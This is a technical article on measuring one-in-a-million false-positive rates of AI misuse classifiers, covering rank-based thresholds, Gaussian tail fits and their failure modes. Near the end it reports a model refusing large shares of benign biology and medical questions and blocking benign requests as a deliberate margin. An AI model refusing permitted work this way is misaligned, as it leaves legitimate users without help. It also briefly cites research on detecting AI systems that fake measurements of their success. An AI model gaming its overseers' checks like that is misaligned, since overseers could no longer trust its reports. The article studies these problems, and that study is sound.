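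The speech researcher George Doddington proposed the "rule of 30" as a rule of thumb for planning such tests. If a test finds at least 30 errors, the true error rate is within 30% of the measured rate, with 90% confidence. At a rate of one in a million, finding 30 errors takes about 30 million benign exchanges. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) extends the rule to other margins: 11 errors are enough for ±50%, and 260 are needed for ±10%. Iyer warns against reading the rule as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors turn up, because the sample size then becomes random. The tester should fix the sample size in advance, based on the error rate they expect.

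### Setting the threshold by rank

The developer usually has to choose the threshold as well as measure the rate. An obvious method is to lower the threshold until the share of flagged benign exchanges in the test set just reaches the target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets with a target of 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had an actual false-positive rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

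Their alternative, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, works with any classifier that produces scores. The developer sets aside n benign exchanges that played no part in training, scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the threshold is the k-th score, the true rate exceeds a limit α only if at least k of the n scores fall below the point where the top α of the benign distribution begins. Each score falls below that point with probability 1 − α, so the probability of exceeding the limit is a binomial sum:

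v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, from j = k to n

The algorithm picks the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, the risk of failure that the developer accepts. It doesn't require knowing the shape of the distribution.

The safest available choice is the highest benign score, where k = n and the sum reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ. If even that exceeds δ, no rank will do. The minimum sample is therefore:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

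With both α and δ at 5%, this comes to 59 exchanges. With α at one in a million, it comes to 3 million, as before, because the condition is another form of the rule of three. With 10 million benign scores, the algorithm can allow four above the threshold, and with 30 million it can allow 20.

Near the minimum sample size, meeting this guarantee means detecting fewer harmful exchanges. A threshold set at the highest of 3 million benign scores typically has a true false-positive rate of about one in 4 million. If the Gaussian model with d′ = 5 held, that threshold would detect about 48% of harmful exchanges, compared with 60% for a threshold with a rate of exactly one in a million.

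With fewer benign scores than the minimum, the guarantee is almost worthless. With 10,000 scores, the developer can be only 1% confident that the rate above the highest score is below one in a million. *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) describes the same failure for false negatives. Once the target rate is well below one divided by the number of examples, methods based on ranks no longer help, and reaching the target requires assumptions about the tail. The umbrella algorithm is still used where targets are looser, and the R package in *HNPclassifier* (2026) extends it to problems with more than two classes.

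### How precise the Gaussian estimate is

The Gaussian model is one such assumption. The analyst computes the mean x̄ and standard deviation s of n benign scores and converts a threshold x into an estimated z-value:

ẑ = (x − x̄) / s

Both x̄ and s vary from sample to sample. In units of the true standard deviation, x̄ has a variance of 1/n and s has a variance of about 1/(2n). An error in x̄ shifts ẑ by the same amount, while an error in s is multiplied by z. For Gaussian data the two errors are independent, so their variances add:

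standard error of ẑ = √((1 + z²/2) / n)

At z = 4.753 with 10,000 scores, the standard error of the estimated z is 0.035. More than 90% of the variance comes from estimating the standard deviation, s, because an error in s has a larger effect the farther the threshold is from the mean. The tail area changes by about 4.95% for each 0.01 change in z, so the standard error of the false-positive rate is about 17% of the rate itself.

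A tester would need about 33 false positives to match that precision by counting, because the relative error of a count is roughly one over its square root. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, finding that many would take about 33 million benign exchanges.

| Benign scores fitted | Standard error of the rate | 95% range, if the true rate is one in a million | Exchanges needed to match it by counting |
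|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55% | 0.34 to 2.9 per million | 3.3 million |
| 10,000 | 17% | 0.71 to 1.4 per million | 33 million |
| 100,000 | 5.5% | 0.90 to 1.1 per million | 330 million |

At this threshold, counting false positives takes about 3,300 times as many scores as fitting a curve for the same precision. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it takes less than four times as many. The fitted model therefore saves a lot of data only where no count is available to check it.

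These error bars cover only sampling error and assume that the scores are Gaussian all the way out to the threshold. If a heavier tail makes the true rate 40 times higher, the calculation still gives one in a million, plus or minus 17%. More data from the bulk of the distribution narrows the error bars but doesn't correct the estimate.

Even if the scores are Gaussian, a threshold at x̄ + 4.753s has a false-positive rate above one in a million about half the time. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, point out that inserting estimates into the Gaussian formula does not control the error, so they add a safety margin. For a single score, a margin of 1.645 standard errors gives about 95% confidence. It raises the threshold from 4.753 to 4.81 standard deviations above the mean with 10,000 scores, and to 4.94 with 1,000. At d′ = 5, detection falls from 60% to 57%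 and 53% respectively. If the Gaussian assumption holds, a fit to 1,000 scores therefore does slightly better than ranking 3 million.

Margins grow much larger when the analyst has to estimate the joint spread of many variables. Tong, Xia and colleagues compared their Gaussian threshold with the umbrella algorithm in three simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 variables, limiting the controlled error to 10% or 20%. The Gaussian threshold almost never exceeded the limit, but in two of the simulations its rate of the other kind of error was 75% to 82%, compared with 25% to 33% for the umbrella algorithm. The simulated data were Gaussian, so the poor result came entirely from the wide margin. A misuse classifier that reduces each exchange to one number avoids this problem.

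### Many exchanges from the same user

Both methods treat every exchange as an independent draw, but real traffic comes in clusters. For example, a biology teacher asks about pathogens all week, or a company's script sends the same template thousands of times. If the classifier flags one of these exchanges, it will probably flag others like it.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If each user contributes m exchanges, and the correlation between two exchanges from the same user is ρ, then:

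design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the sample size divided by this number. Suppose a developer collects 3 million benign exchanges, 50 from each of 60,000 users, and the correlation between flags from the same user is 0.1. The design effect is 5.9, so the sample is equivalent to about 508,000 independent exchanges. If the classifier flags none of them, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is roughly six in a million, instead of the one in a million that 3 million independent exchanges would support.

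Clustering also increases the fitted curve's error, though by less than it does for counting in this example. If the scores have a within-user correlation of 0.1 and the differences between users are Gaussian, the standard error from 10,000 scores rises from 17% to about 24%. Clustering mainly affects the estimate of the mean, which contributes little to the error at high thresholds. This result depends on the Gaussian model, and one user with an unusual template can add a cluster of very high scores that a single bell curve doesn't describe.

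Testers of fingerprint and face recognition faced the same problem. Mansfield and Wayman caution that ten samples from each of 100 people give less certainty than one sample from each of 1,000, and advise recruiting as many people as possible before collecting more samples from each. A developer with traffic logs can do this easily by drawing one exchange per user. But such a sample gives a person who writes once a month the same weight as a script that runs all day, so the developer must reweight it to recover the rate per exchange. The developer can instead keep all the exchanges and compute the error bar by repeatedly resampling users, keeping each user's exchanges together.

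### Harmful exchanges among the benign ones

Ordinary traffic is a plentiful source of benign exchanges, but it can contain enough harmful ones to distort an estimate of a one-in-a-million false-positive rate. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 60% of those, harmful exchanges alone produce six flags per million. A classifier with no false positives would still show a flag rate of six in a million, and one with a false-positive rate of one in a million would show seven.

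The gap between the flag rate and the false-positive rate depends on how strict the threshold is. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% on live traffic, or 500 flags per million. At the same base rate, at most ten of those flags could be harmful exchanges, so the two rates would be almost the same. At seven flags per million, the rates differ by a factor of seven, and someone has to read the flagged exchanges to determine the false-positive rate.

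A few harmful exchanges barely affect the Gaussian fit, since a sample of 10,000 from such traffic contains one only about a tenth of the time. A carelessly built test set can distort the fit much more. If d′ is 5 and 0.1% of the supposedly benign items are harmful, they widen the fitted curve enough to overstate a rate of one in a million by 37%. If 1% are harmful, the fitted rate is 13 times the true rate. With the same 1% and 60% detection, counting gives a rate of 0.6%, which is 6,000 times the true rate.

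Reviewing the flagged items removes most of this contamination, but reviewers make mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 million exchanges, the system flags 600 harmful exchanges and 100 benign ones. If reviewers mislabel 5% of each group, they mark 30 harmful exchanges as benign and 5 benign ones as harmful, so they report 125 false positives instead of 100. If the true rate were one in 10 million, there would be only 10 false positives, but the reviewers would report about 40. As a classifier improves, reviewers' errors account for more of its measured false-positive rate.

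Mansfield and Wayman note that data collection mistakes may easily outnumber a biometric device's own errors. Automated labels have the same weakness. During a public test of its classifiers in February 2025, Anthropic used a language model to judge whether answers contained harmful detail. The company later found that 0.26% of all submissions to this grader would have had a different outcome on a rerun. A labeller with that error rate on ordinary traffic would mislabel 2,600 exchanges per million.

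### Who has to extrapolate

Large services can count false positives directly in a silent trial, also called a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live traffic but its flags have no effect on users. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their 0.05% figure this way. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, a service with a billion exchanges a day would have about 1,000 false positives daily and would reach the 30 errors required by Doddington's rule in about 43 minutes. It should still run the trial for longer, because an hour of traffic represents only some time zones and some kinds of work.

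Labelling is then the bottleneck. At the base rate and detection rate used above, the classifier would also raise 6,000 correct flags a day, and someone has to separate these from the false ones. They only need to label a random sample, because the false-positive rate is the flag rate multiplied by the share of flags that are false. If one flag in seven is false, about 180 labelled flags are enough to estimate the rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, and about 1,600 are enough to estimate it to within 10%. At ten minutes per flag, that is 30 or 270 hours of work by people who can tell legitimate virology from an attempt to build a weapon. The developer must repeat the work for every language, product or category of harm that needs its own estimate, and after each change to the classifier.

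Smaller samples of live traffic give much less information about false-positive rates. Anthropic's first system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which is 3,800 times one in a million, yet the increase was not statistically significant. The model already refuses some requests without a classifier, and in a sample of 5,000 conversations, chance variation in those refusals can hide an increase that small. To set thresholds, Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, with a target rate of 0.1% for some of their classifiers. At that rate, 30,000 conversations would produce about 30 flags, so no extrapolation is necessary.

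At a false-positive rate of one in a million, a service with a million exchanges a day would need a month to collect 30 false positives, and one with 100,000 a day would need most of a year. A developer who has to set a threshold before release has no live traffic. An outside evaluator may have access to the classifier but not to users' exchanges, and would have to write or buy millions of benign ones. People in these positions need a fitted curve or methods that deliberately generate rare false positives.

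An October 2026 audit (Tuzhykov, 2026, in *SITO*) is a good example of what an outside evaluator can honestly report. It tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. A software company commissioned the audit on behalf of the vendor. The vendor's own documentation for a related model gives no false-positive rate on benign text. The test set contained 2,332 synthetic messages and conversations, about half of them harmless, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages.

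In three of the six categories of harm, the service flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English cases. Tuzhykov reports each result as 0%, with a 95% Wilson interval reaching up to 3.2%. The Wilson interval is another standard choice for small samples, and its upper end here is close to the exact binomial limit.

Tuzhykov then uses that limit to calculate precision. If 1% of messages are harmful, the observed rates imply that every flag in these categories is correct. At the upper limit for false positives and the lower limit for detection, only about one flag in five is correct, which the audit reports as the conservative bound. If one message in 100,000 is harmful, the same limits mean that as few as one flag in about 4,100 could be correct. The data are also consistent with a false-positive rate of one in a million, but ruling out a higher rate would require about 2,600 times as many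 harmless cases as the whole test set contains.

A count of zero false positives can change when the test is repeated. Tuzhykov ran all the cases three times on the same version of the service, and 3.2% of them received different decisions across the runs. In the romance scam category, the service flagged no harmless English cases in the first and third runs but one in the second.

The audit also had both of the problems with benign samples. Some of the harmless cases were harmful ones with a few words changed to remove the harm. A language model checked the first batch and judged that 38 of the 71 written by Gemini were still harmful, compared with 4 of the 90 written by Claude. Tuzhykov had the faulty kind rewritten and then reviewed every case where the checking model disagreed with the label. Many cases also came from shared prompts or were edited copies of others, so they were not independent,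 and Tuzhykov acknowledges that this may make the intervals too narrow.

All but 99 of the 1,153 harmless cases resembled harmful ones in topic or wording, so the results are pessimistic for ordinary traffic. Across all languages, the service flagged 5.8% of the minimally edited cases and 1.3% of legitimate messages on the same topics. It flagged none of the 358 educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated messages, which by the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.8% on the false-positive rate for these texts and messages. Tuzhykov recommends that each platform measure the false-positive rate on a sample of its own traffic.

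## When a Gaussian tail can be trusted

Many classifiers compute their score as a sum. The log-odds from the probe of Alfano and colleagues, for example, are a weighted sum. This gives a theoretical reason to expect a bell curve, because by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent contributions is close to Gaussian if no single contribution dominates, whatever their individual distributions. But a sum needs far more contributions to be close to Gaussian in the tail, where the threshold lies, than near the mean.

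### What training does to the sum

Training gives the most weight to features that separate harmful from benign text, so a few features can dominate the score even when the classifier has thousands of inputs. Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, analysed this effect in a model where every input is a combination of independent factors. A few informative factors shift with the class, and the rest are noise. The score is close to Gaussian unless the classifier's weights align with a non-Gaussian factor, and training aligns them with the informative factors. Mai and Liao proved that if each informative factor is Gaussian within each class, the classifier has the same error rate as it would on Gaussian data with the same means and covariances. Otherwise, the error rate can depend on the factors' full distributions.

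Features that indicate misuse are unlikely to be Gaussian. For example, a feature that responds to pathogen names would be near zero for most benign exchanges and high for a few. Suppose such a feature follows an exponential distribution and supplies a tenth of the score's variance, while the rest of the sum is exactly Gaussian. If we set the threshold as though the whole score were Gaussian, a target false-positive rate of 1% would give an actual rate of 1.14%, a small error, but a target of one in a million would give 9.8 in a million.

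Mai and Liao's result concerns the error rate averaged over all inputs. Even where their condition holds, a misfit that affects a few exchanges in a million barely changes that average.

### Absolute and relative error

Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen independently worked out how fast sums approach the Gaussian, in 1941 and 1942. Let Z be the sum of n independent contributions with the same distribution, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Φ(x) be the share of the standard Gaussian below x. Then for every x:

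|P(Z ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ Cρ / √n

Here ρ is the average cubed distance of a single contribution from its mean, measured in standard deviations. It is at least 1, and the constant C is below 0.4748. With 4,096 contributions and ρ = 1, the bound is 0.74%. At the threshold where the Gaussian rate is one in a million, the theorem allows any true rate from zero to about 7,400 in a million. Reducing the bound to one in a million would take 225 billion contributions. A later version of the theorem gives a bound that shrinks with distance from the mean, but at this threshold it still allows an error of 0.44%.

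The Berry-Esseen theorem bounds the absolute error, which is the difference between the true and Gaussian probabilities, but a developer needs to know the relative error, which depends on their ratio. *Cramér-type moderate deviation of normal approximation for unbounded exchangeable pairs* (2019) draws the same distinction and names the theory that deals with ratios after the mathematician Harald Cramér.

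Cramér worked on insurance, where an unusually large sum of claims can ruin an insurer. He wanted to know how large an error an insurer makes by treating that sum as Gaussian. *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (Cramér, 2018), a translation of his 1938 paper, begins by showing that the existing bounds on absolute error guarantee that the ratio of the true tail to the Gaussian one approaches 1 only for z below about half the square root of ln n. Applied literally, this limit would require more than 10³⁹ contributions to reach z = 4.753.

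Cramér then derived a formula for the ratio itself. Its first terms depend on two properties of the sum. The skewness S measures asymmetry and is positive when the upper tail is the longer one. The excess kurtosis K measures the weight of the tails. Both are zero for a Gaussian. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations by Stein's method under dependence*, give the correction explicitly:

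true tail / Gaussian tail ≈ exp( S·z³/6 + (K − 3S²)·z⁴/24 )

A departure from the Gaussian that is negligible near the mean can be large at the threshold, because the first term contains z cubed and the second contains z to the fourth power. At the one-in-a-million threshold, z = 4.753, S is multiplied by 17.9 and K by 21.3, compared with 2.1 and 1.2 at the 1% threshold, z = 2.326.

The Gaussian approximation improves as more contributions are added, because the skewness of the sum falls in proportion to 1/√n and its excess kurtosis in proportion to 1/n. If each contribution has a skewness of 1 and the kurtosis term is ignored, the Gaussian rate at the 1% threshold is within 10% of the true rate once there are about 490 contributions. The same accuracy at one in a million takes about 35,000, which is more inputs than a typical probe has.

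The formula rests on two main assumptions by Cramér: the contributions are independent, and large values of a single contribution become rare at least exponentially fast. If the second assumption fails, one extreme contribution can push the whole sum over the threshold. Liu and colleagues relax the first. Their version covers sums in which each bounded contribution depends only on a limited group of others. The leading part of their error bound grows with the square of the group's size, so it is 100 times larger for groups of ten than for groups of one.

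The Gaussian can also overestimate the tail. Cramér pointed out that a sum of bounded contributions has a maximum, beyond which the true rate is zero. In an example from Liu and colleagues, every contribution is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sum of n such contributions has zero skewness and an excess kurtosis of −2/n, so its tail is thinner than the Gaussian one. Overestimating the tail is the safe error for a developer worried about false alarms, because the true false-positive rate is lower than the estimate.

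### Departures too small to notice

The gamma distribution, which is right-skewed, shows how much a slight asymmetry can matter. With a skewness of 0.1, its curve looks almost exactly like a bell curve. The table gives the true false-positive rate at four thresholds, divided by the rate calculated from a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation. It covers this gamma distribution, the earlier example with one exponential feature, and a Student's t distribution with 66 degrees of freedom, which is symmetric but has an excess kurtosis of 0.097.

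| Distribution of benign scores | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, skewness 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.54 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Student's t, 66 degrees of freedom | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Gaussian plus one exponential feature | 1.14 | 1.53 | 2.4 | 9.8 |

For the gamma distribution, the correction formula gives 1.21 at the 1% threshold and 4.4 at the one-in-a-million threshold, both close to the exact values. If the developer knew the distribution, they could restore the intended rate by raising the threshold from 4.75 to 5.12 standard deviations above the mean.

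A normality test may not detect the problem. In a sample of n Gaussian scores, the standard error is about √(6/n) for the skewness and √(24/n) for the excess kurtosis. With 10,000 scores, these are 0.024 and 0.049. A skewness of 0.1 is then four standard errors from zero, and a test would almost certainly detect it. An excess kurtosis of 0.097 is only two standard errors away, and a test at the usual 5% level would miss it about half the time. A sample can therefore pass every normality test even when the true rate is four times the prediction. With 1,000 scores, the standard error of the skewness is 0.077, so most samples from the gamma distribution would pass too.

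A developer could instead estimate the skewness and kurtosis from the sample and put them into the correction formula, but the formula multiplies the errors in these estimates as well. With 10,000 scores, an error of one standard error in the kurtosis alone changes the estimated rate by a factor of 2.8. Getting the correction right to within about 10% takes roughly 1.3 million scores, whereas 10,000 scores give 17% precision if the developer assumes a Gaussian. Most of the fitted curve's apparent precision comes from assuming that S and K are zero. Even 1.3 million scores are enough only if the finer details of the shape, which the formula leaves out, have little effect.

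### Probabilities, log-odds and calibrated scores

The argument from sums applies to log-odds, not to the probabilities computed from them. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its distribution can't be Gaussian. A good classifier gives most benign inputs probabilities near 0, and their distribution has a long tail to the right.

Fitting a Gaussian on the wrong scale can produce a much larger error than any in the table. In the earlier example, benign log-odds were Gaussian with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the correct threshold for one in a million was a probability of 0.76. The corresponding probabilities have a mean of 0.0072 and a standard deviation of 0.0168. A developer who fitted a Gaussian to these probabilities would put the threshold at 0.087. About 0.75% of benign exchanges score above that, which is 7,500 times the intended rate.

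Log-odds are a better starting point, but their tail may still not be Gaussian. Some rescaling would make the benign scores of any continuous classifier exactly Gaussian, but finding it in the far tail requires knowing the score that one benign exchange in a million exceeds, which is what the developer is trying to estimate.

There is a stricter requirement for scores that are meant as measures of evidence. A score x is a calibrated log-likelihood ratio if it is eˣ times as common among harmful exchanges as among benign ones:

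f_H(x) = eˣ · f_B(x)

If a classifier is trained with equal weight on harmful and benign text, its log-odds should satisfy this equation. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, worked out what the equation implies for software that decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Applied to misuse classifiers, their argument starts with benign scores that are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Multiplying the benign density by eˣ gives the harmful density, which is a Gaussian with mean μ + σ² and the same variance, scaled by e^(μ + σ²/2). The area under the harmful density must be 1, so this factor must also be 1. Therefore μ = −σ²/2, and the harmful mean is +σ²/2.

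The two means are σ² apart, which is σ standard deviations, so d′ = σ. Therefore, if calibrated scores are Gaussian for one class, they are also Gaussian for the other, with variance d′² in both classes and means of −d′²/2 and +d′²/2. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) restates this result and adds that the absolute value of each mean equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

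This provides a quick check, because d′ alone determines both curves. At d′ = 5, the means are −12.5 and 12.5 and the standard deviation is 5. The example with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1.5 fails the check, since calibrated Gaussian scores with that mean would have a standard deviation of 3.46. The threshold for a one-in-a-million false-positive rate would then be at log-odds of 10.5 instead of 1.13. The scores in the example can still be Gaussian, but their log-odds can't be taken literally as evidence.

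Calibrated Gaussian scores must also have equal spreads in the two classes. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer observed that scores from real speaker recognition systems generally don't, and concluded that well-calibrated real scores won't be Gaussian. Their own data came close to equal spreads, however. They tested a system on 25 sets of recordings of different lengths, plotted both error rates on Gaussian scales, and found an average slope of magnitude 0.99, where equal spreads would give 1. Calibrating the scores with the Gaussian formulas worked as well as the usual method, logistic regression, with an average loss of 0.375 against 0.376. But they measured the slope only for error rates between 0.1% and 50%, and even the lowest of these is 1,000 times higher than one in a million. They don't recommend the Gaussian method for general use, because it is likely to fail on scores that aren't Gaussian.

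Calibration also limits the false-positive rate without any Gaussian assumption. Scores above a threshold t are at least eᵗ times rarer among benign exchanges than among harmful ones, so the false-positive rate can't exceed e⁻ᵗ. A threshold at log-odds of 13.8 therefore keeps it below one in a million whatever the shape of the distribution. If the scores are Gaussian with d′ = 5, using this threshold instead of the one calculated from the Gaussian tail lowers the detection rate from 60% to 40%. But the limit holds only if the scores are calibrated at likelihood ratios of a million to one, and a test set of a few thousand benign exchanges is too small to check that.

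### Checks that can expose a bad fit

The simplest check is a normal-probability plot. The analyst sorts the benign scores and plots each one against the z-value expected at that rank in a Gaussian sample. Gaussian scores fall on a straight line, while a heavy upper tail bends the line upwards at the right. The highest few scores matter most for extrapolation, but they also vary most by chance. Among 10,000 scores from the gamma distribution above, the highest typically lies 0.23 standard deviations above the line, with a chance scatter of about 0.3. The hundredth highest lies only 0.07 above the line, with a scatter of 0.04. An analyst could easily mistake such a plot for a straight line.

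Another common plot, the detection error tradeoff (DET) plot, uses both classes. Martin, Doddington and colleagues introduced it in 1997 in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*. It is the z-transformed ROC curve with misses in place of detections, so Gaussian scores again give a straight line, with a slope of −1 if the two classes have equal spreads. Curves from speaker and language recognition systems were approximately straight over much of their range, which Martin and colleagues took as visual confirmation that the scores were close to Gaussian.

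A DET plot depends only on the order of the scores, so it looks the same for probabilities as for log-odds. A straight line shows that some rescaling would make both classes Gaussian, but the developer may have fitted the Gaussian on a different scale. Martin and colleagues also cut their plots off at 0.05%, which is slightly more than three standard deviations from the mean and 500 times one in a million.

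A more direct check compares the predicted and counted false positives at several thresholds, such as those for 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. This tests the curve on the scale where the developer fitted it and shows whether the misfit grows further into the tail. With 10,000 scores from the gamma distribution, the analyst would expect 10 flags at the 0.1% threshold and find about 15. A Gaussian sample would produce at least that many about 8% of the time, so the result would be suspicious but not conclusive. With 100,000 scores, the analyst would find about 154 flags instead of 100 at the 0.1% threshold and about 21 instead of 10 at the 0.01% threshold, and could rule out the Gaussian.

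The trend also gives a rough estimate of the error further into the tail. If skewness is the main cause, the logarithm of the ratio grows with z³, so it is 3.6 times as large at one in a million as at 0.1%. For the three distributions in the table, this rule predicts ratios of 4.8, 2.4 and 4.7 at one in a million, while the true ratios are 4.5, 4.3 and 9.8. The rule is close for the gamma distribution, where skewness is the cause, and too low by a factor of about two for the others. Given enough scores, agreement at all three thresholds is good evidence for the curve down to about 0.01%, but extrapolating the remaining factor of 100 to one in a million still depends on the assumed shape.

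### Two fits that researchers compared with counts

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied how to detect an AI system manipulating the measurements of its success, and used Gaussian curves to set a threshold without labels. In one of their data sets, short programs either left a diamond in a vault or removed it and faked the sensor readings. Two probes scored each program, and faked successes tended to score lower than real ones. They fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to the unlabelled scores, took the lower one to be the fakes, and set the threshold so that 5% of the fakes would get through. According to the true labels, 3.8% of the fakes got through with one probe and 3.5% with the other.

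This is a good result for a method that used no labels, but a 5% target lies only 1.64 standard deviations from the mean. The actual rates correspond to 1.77 and 1.81, so the fit was off by 0.13 and 0.17 standard deviations. At a target of one in a million, the same error would change the rate by a factor of about two, and the error could well be larger. Roger and colleagues also caution that real data may form several clusters within each class. Alfano's and Cunningham's teams later set their thresholds by counting flags instead.

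Researchers working on text watermarks have tested Gaussian tails at much lower rates. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its output. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine which part of the vocabulary counts as "green", and the model favours green words. The detector counts the green words in a text, converts the count to a z-value and calculates the false-positive rate from the Gaussian tail. Human-written text is the equivalent of benign traffic.

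The first studies of these watermarks checked false-positive rates on only about 500 unwatermarked texts. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) with ten secret keys each, for a million tests of each variant. The measured false-positive rates were much higher than the Gaussian estimates, especially at strict thresholds.

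They found two causes. The first was the shape of the distribution. In another scheme they tested, each token of ordinary text adds an exponentially distributed amount to the score, so the total follows a gamma distribution. For a text of 400 tokens, this is the distribution in the table, with a skewness of 0.1. For 256 tokens, the true rate is 6.2 times the Gaussian estimate when that estimate is one in a million. The second cause was repetition. When a phrase recurs, the key produces the same values again, so the contributions are no longer independent. An ordinary passage about a genus of insects, full of repeated formatting, looked so much like watermarked text that the test gave it a p-value of 10⁻²¹.

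Fernandez and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with the exact distribution for each scheme and counted each repeated sequence only once. The predicted and counted rates then matched, except that the variant whose key ignores the preceding words produced slightly more false positives than predicted. At a rate of one in a million, a million tests should produce only one false positive, so the counts are solid evidence only down to rates of about one in 100,000.

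Other watermark studies reached similar conclusions. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a 2023 study of the green-word scheme, found that a false-positive rate of 0.1% on short texts required a z-value close to 4, where the Gaussian predicts about 0.003%. Ignoring repeats removed most of the gap between predicted and counted rates. For Meta's watermark *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) rejected the Gaussian because their scores have heavy tails, and used a gamma curve with the correct mean and variance instead. Their score weights some tokens more than others, which makes it slightly more skewed than the gamma curve. If the weights are evenly spread over their permitted range, the resulting error at one in a million is less than 20% for a 400-token text.

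*ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) presents a watermark whose score is an average of uniformly distributed values. The score's exact distribution is symmetric and has slightly thinner tails than a Gaussian, so the Gaussian approximation overestimates the false-positive rate. Wang and Li still set the thresholds in their experiments from scores on human-written text, and suggest using the exact formula when no such text is available for calibration.

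Watermark designers can derive the distribution of their scores because they choose the random values used to compute them. A misuse classifier's scores on benign exchanges depend on what people write and what the classifier learned in training, so its developer can't derive their distribution.

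## How scores and traffic depart from the Gaussian

A developer who can't derive the distribution of benign scores can still look for the common ways it departs from a Gaussian. Some of these departures multiply the false-positive rate at a one-in-a-million threshold by two or three, and others by a hundred or more. The departures that cause larger errors aren't reliably easier to see in a sample of 10,000 scores.

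### Benign users who resemble misusers

Virologists ask about dangerous pathogens. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, ask for working exploits. Their exchanges are benign but look like misuse, so they tend to score higher than other traffic. Suppose 0.1% of benign exchanges come from such a group and score three standard deviations higher than the rest, with the same spread. A threshold at 4.753 flags one in a million of the ordinary exchanges. It lies only 1.753 standard deviations above the group's own mean, so it flags 4% of the group's exchanges. The overall rate is:

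0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.0398 ≈ 41 in a million

The true rate is therefore about 41 times the forecast, and 0.1% of the traffic accounts for 98% of the false flags. A sample of 10,000 benign exchanges contains only about ten from this group. Including them in the fit raises the threshold only from 4.753 to 4.777, where the true rate is still 39 times the target. The table gives the ratio of the true rate to the forecast for other groups, with the threshold at 4.753.

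| Group's share of benign traffic | Scores 1 SD higher | 2 SD higher | 3 SD higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1.09 | 4 | 41 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 31 | 400 |

Normality tests would usually miss the group in the example. The group gives the pooled scores a skewness of 0.03 and an excess kurtosis of 0.08, which are only 1.1 and 1.6 standard errors from zero in a sample of 10,000. Extrapolating from lower thresholds fails too. At the 0.1% threshold, the true rate is 1.4 times the Gaussian rate. Attributing that excess to skewness would give a ratio of about 3.4 at one in a million, where the actual ratio is 39.

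Reading the highest-scoring benign exchanges works better. About four of the top ten in the sample would come from the group, although it supplies only one exchange in 1,000. Once the developer identifies the group, 1,000 exchanges from similar users would produce about 40 flags, enough to measure the group's false-positive rate by counting. Multiplying that rate by the group's share of traffic gives its contribution to the total false-positive rate.

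Published results show shifts of about one standard deviation or more. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of short security questions. If its scores were Gaussian with equal spreads, that gap would correspond to a shift of 0.96 standard deviations. At a threshold that flags one in a million ordinary prompts, the same shift would make security questions about 74 times as likely to be flagged as ordinary prompts, instead of ten times. Kramár and colleagues also found that the probe flagged 11.5% of longer benign conversations about security. The percentages for this test are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that it had only 61 conversations.

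The differences are larger in biology. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave the model eight sets of benign questions. Claude Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions, depending on the set, compared with the announced average of under 5% of sessions. On a Gaussian scale, 8.0% and 99.4% are 3.9 standard deviations apart. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the text questions.

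The highest refusal rate came from a test of rare-disease diagnosis, where every refusal was an empty reply with a code marking it as blocked. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the prompt for the 1,115 refused cases, the system still refused 1,011 of them. Rates also varied widely within the set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, where 92.3% of the refusals concerned basic science. The published counts imply that the system refused about 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the clinical ones.

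Much of this was deliberate. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because harmless and dangerous work can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests that the classifiers block on purpose, and says this margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A developer with such a policy has to decide whether these blocks count as false positives before estimating the rate.

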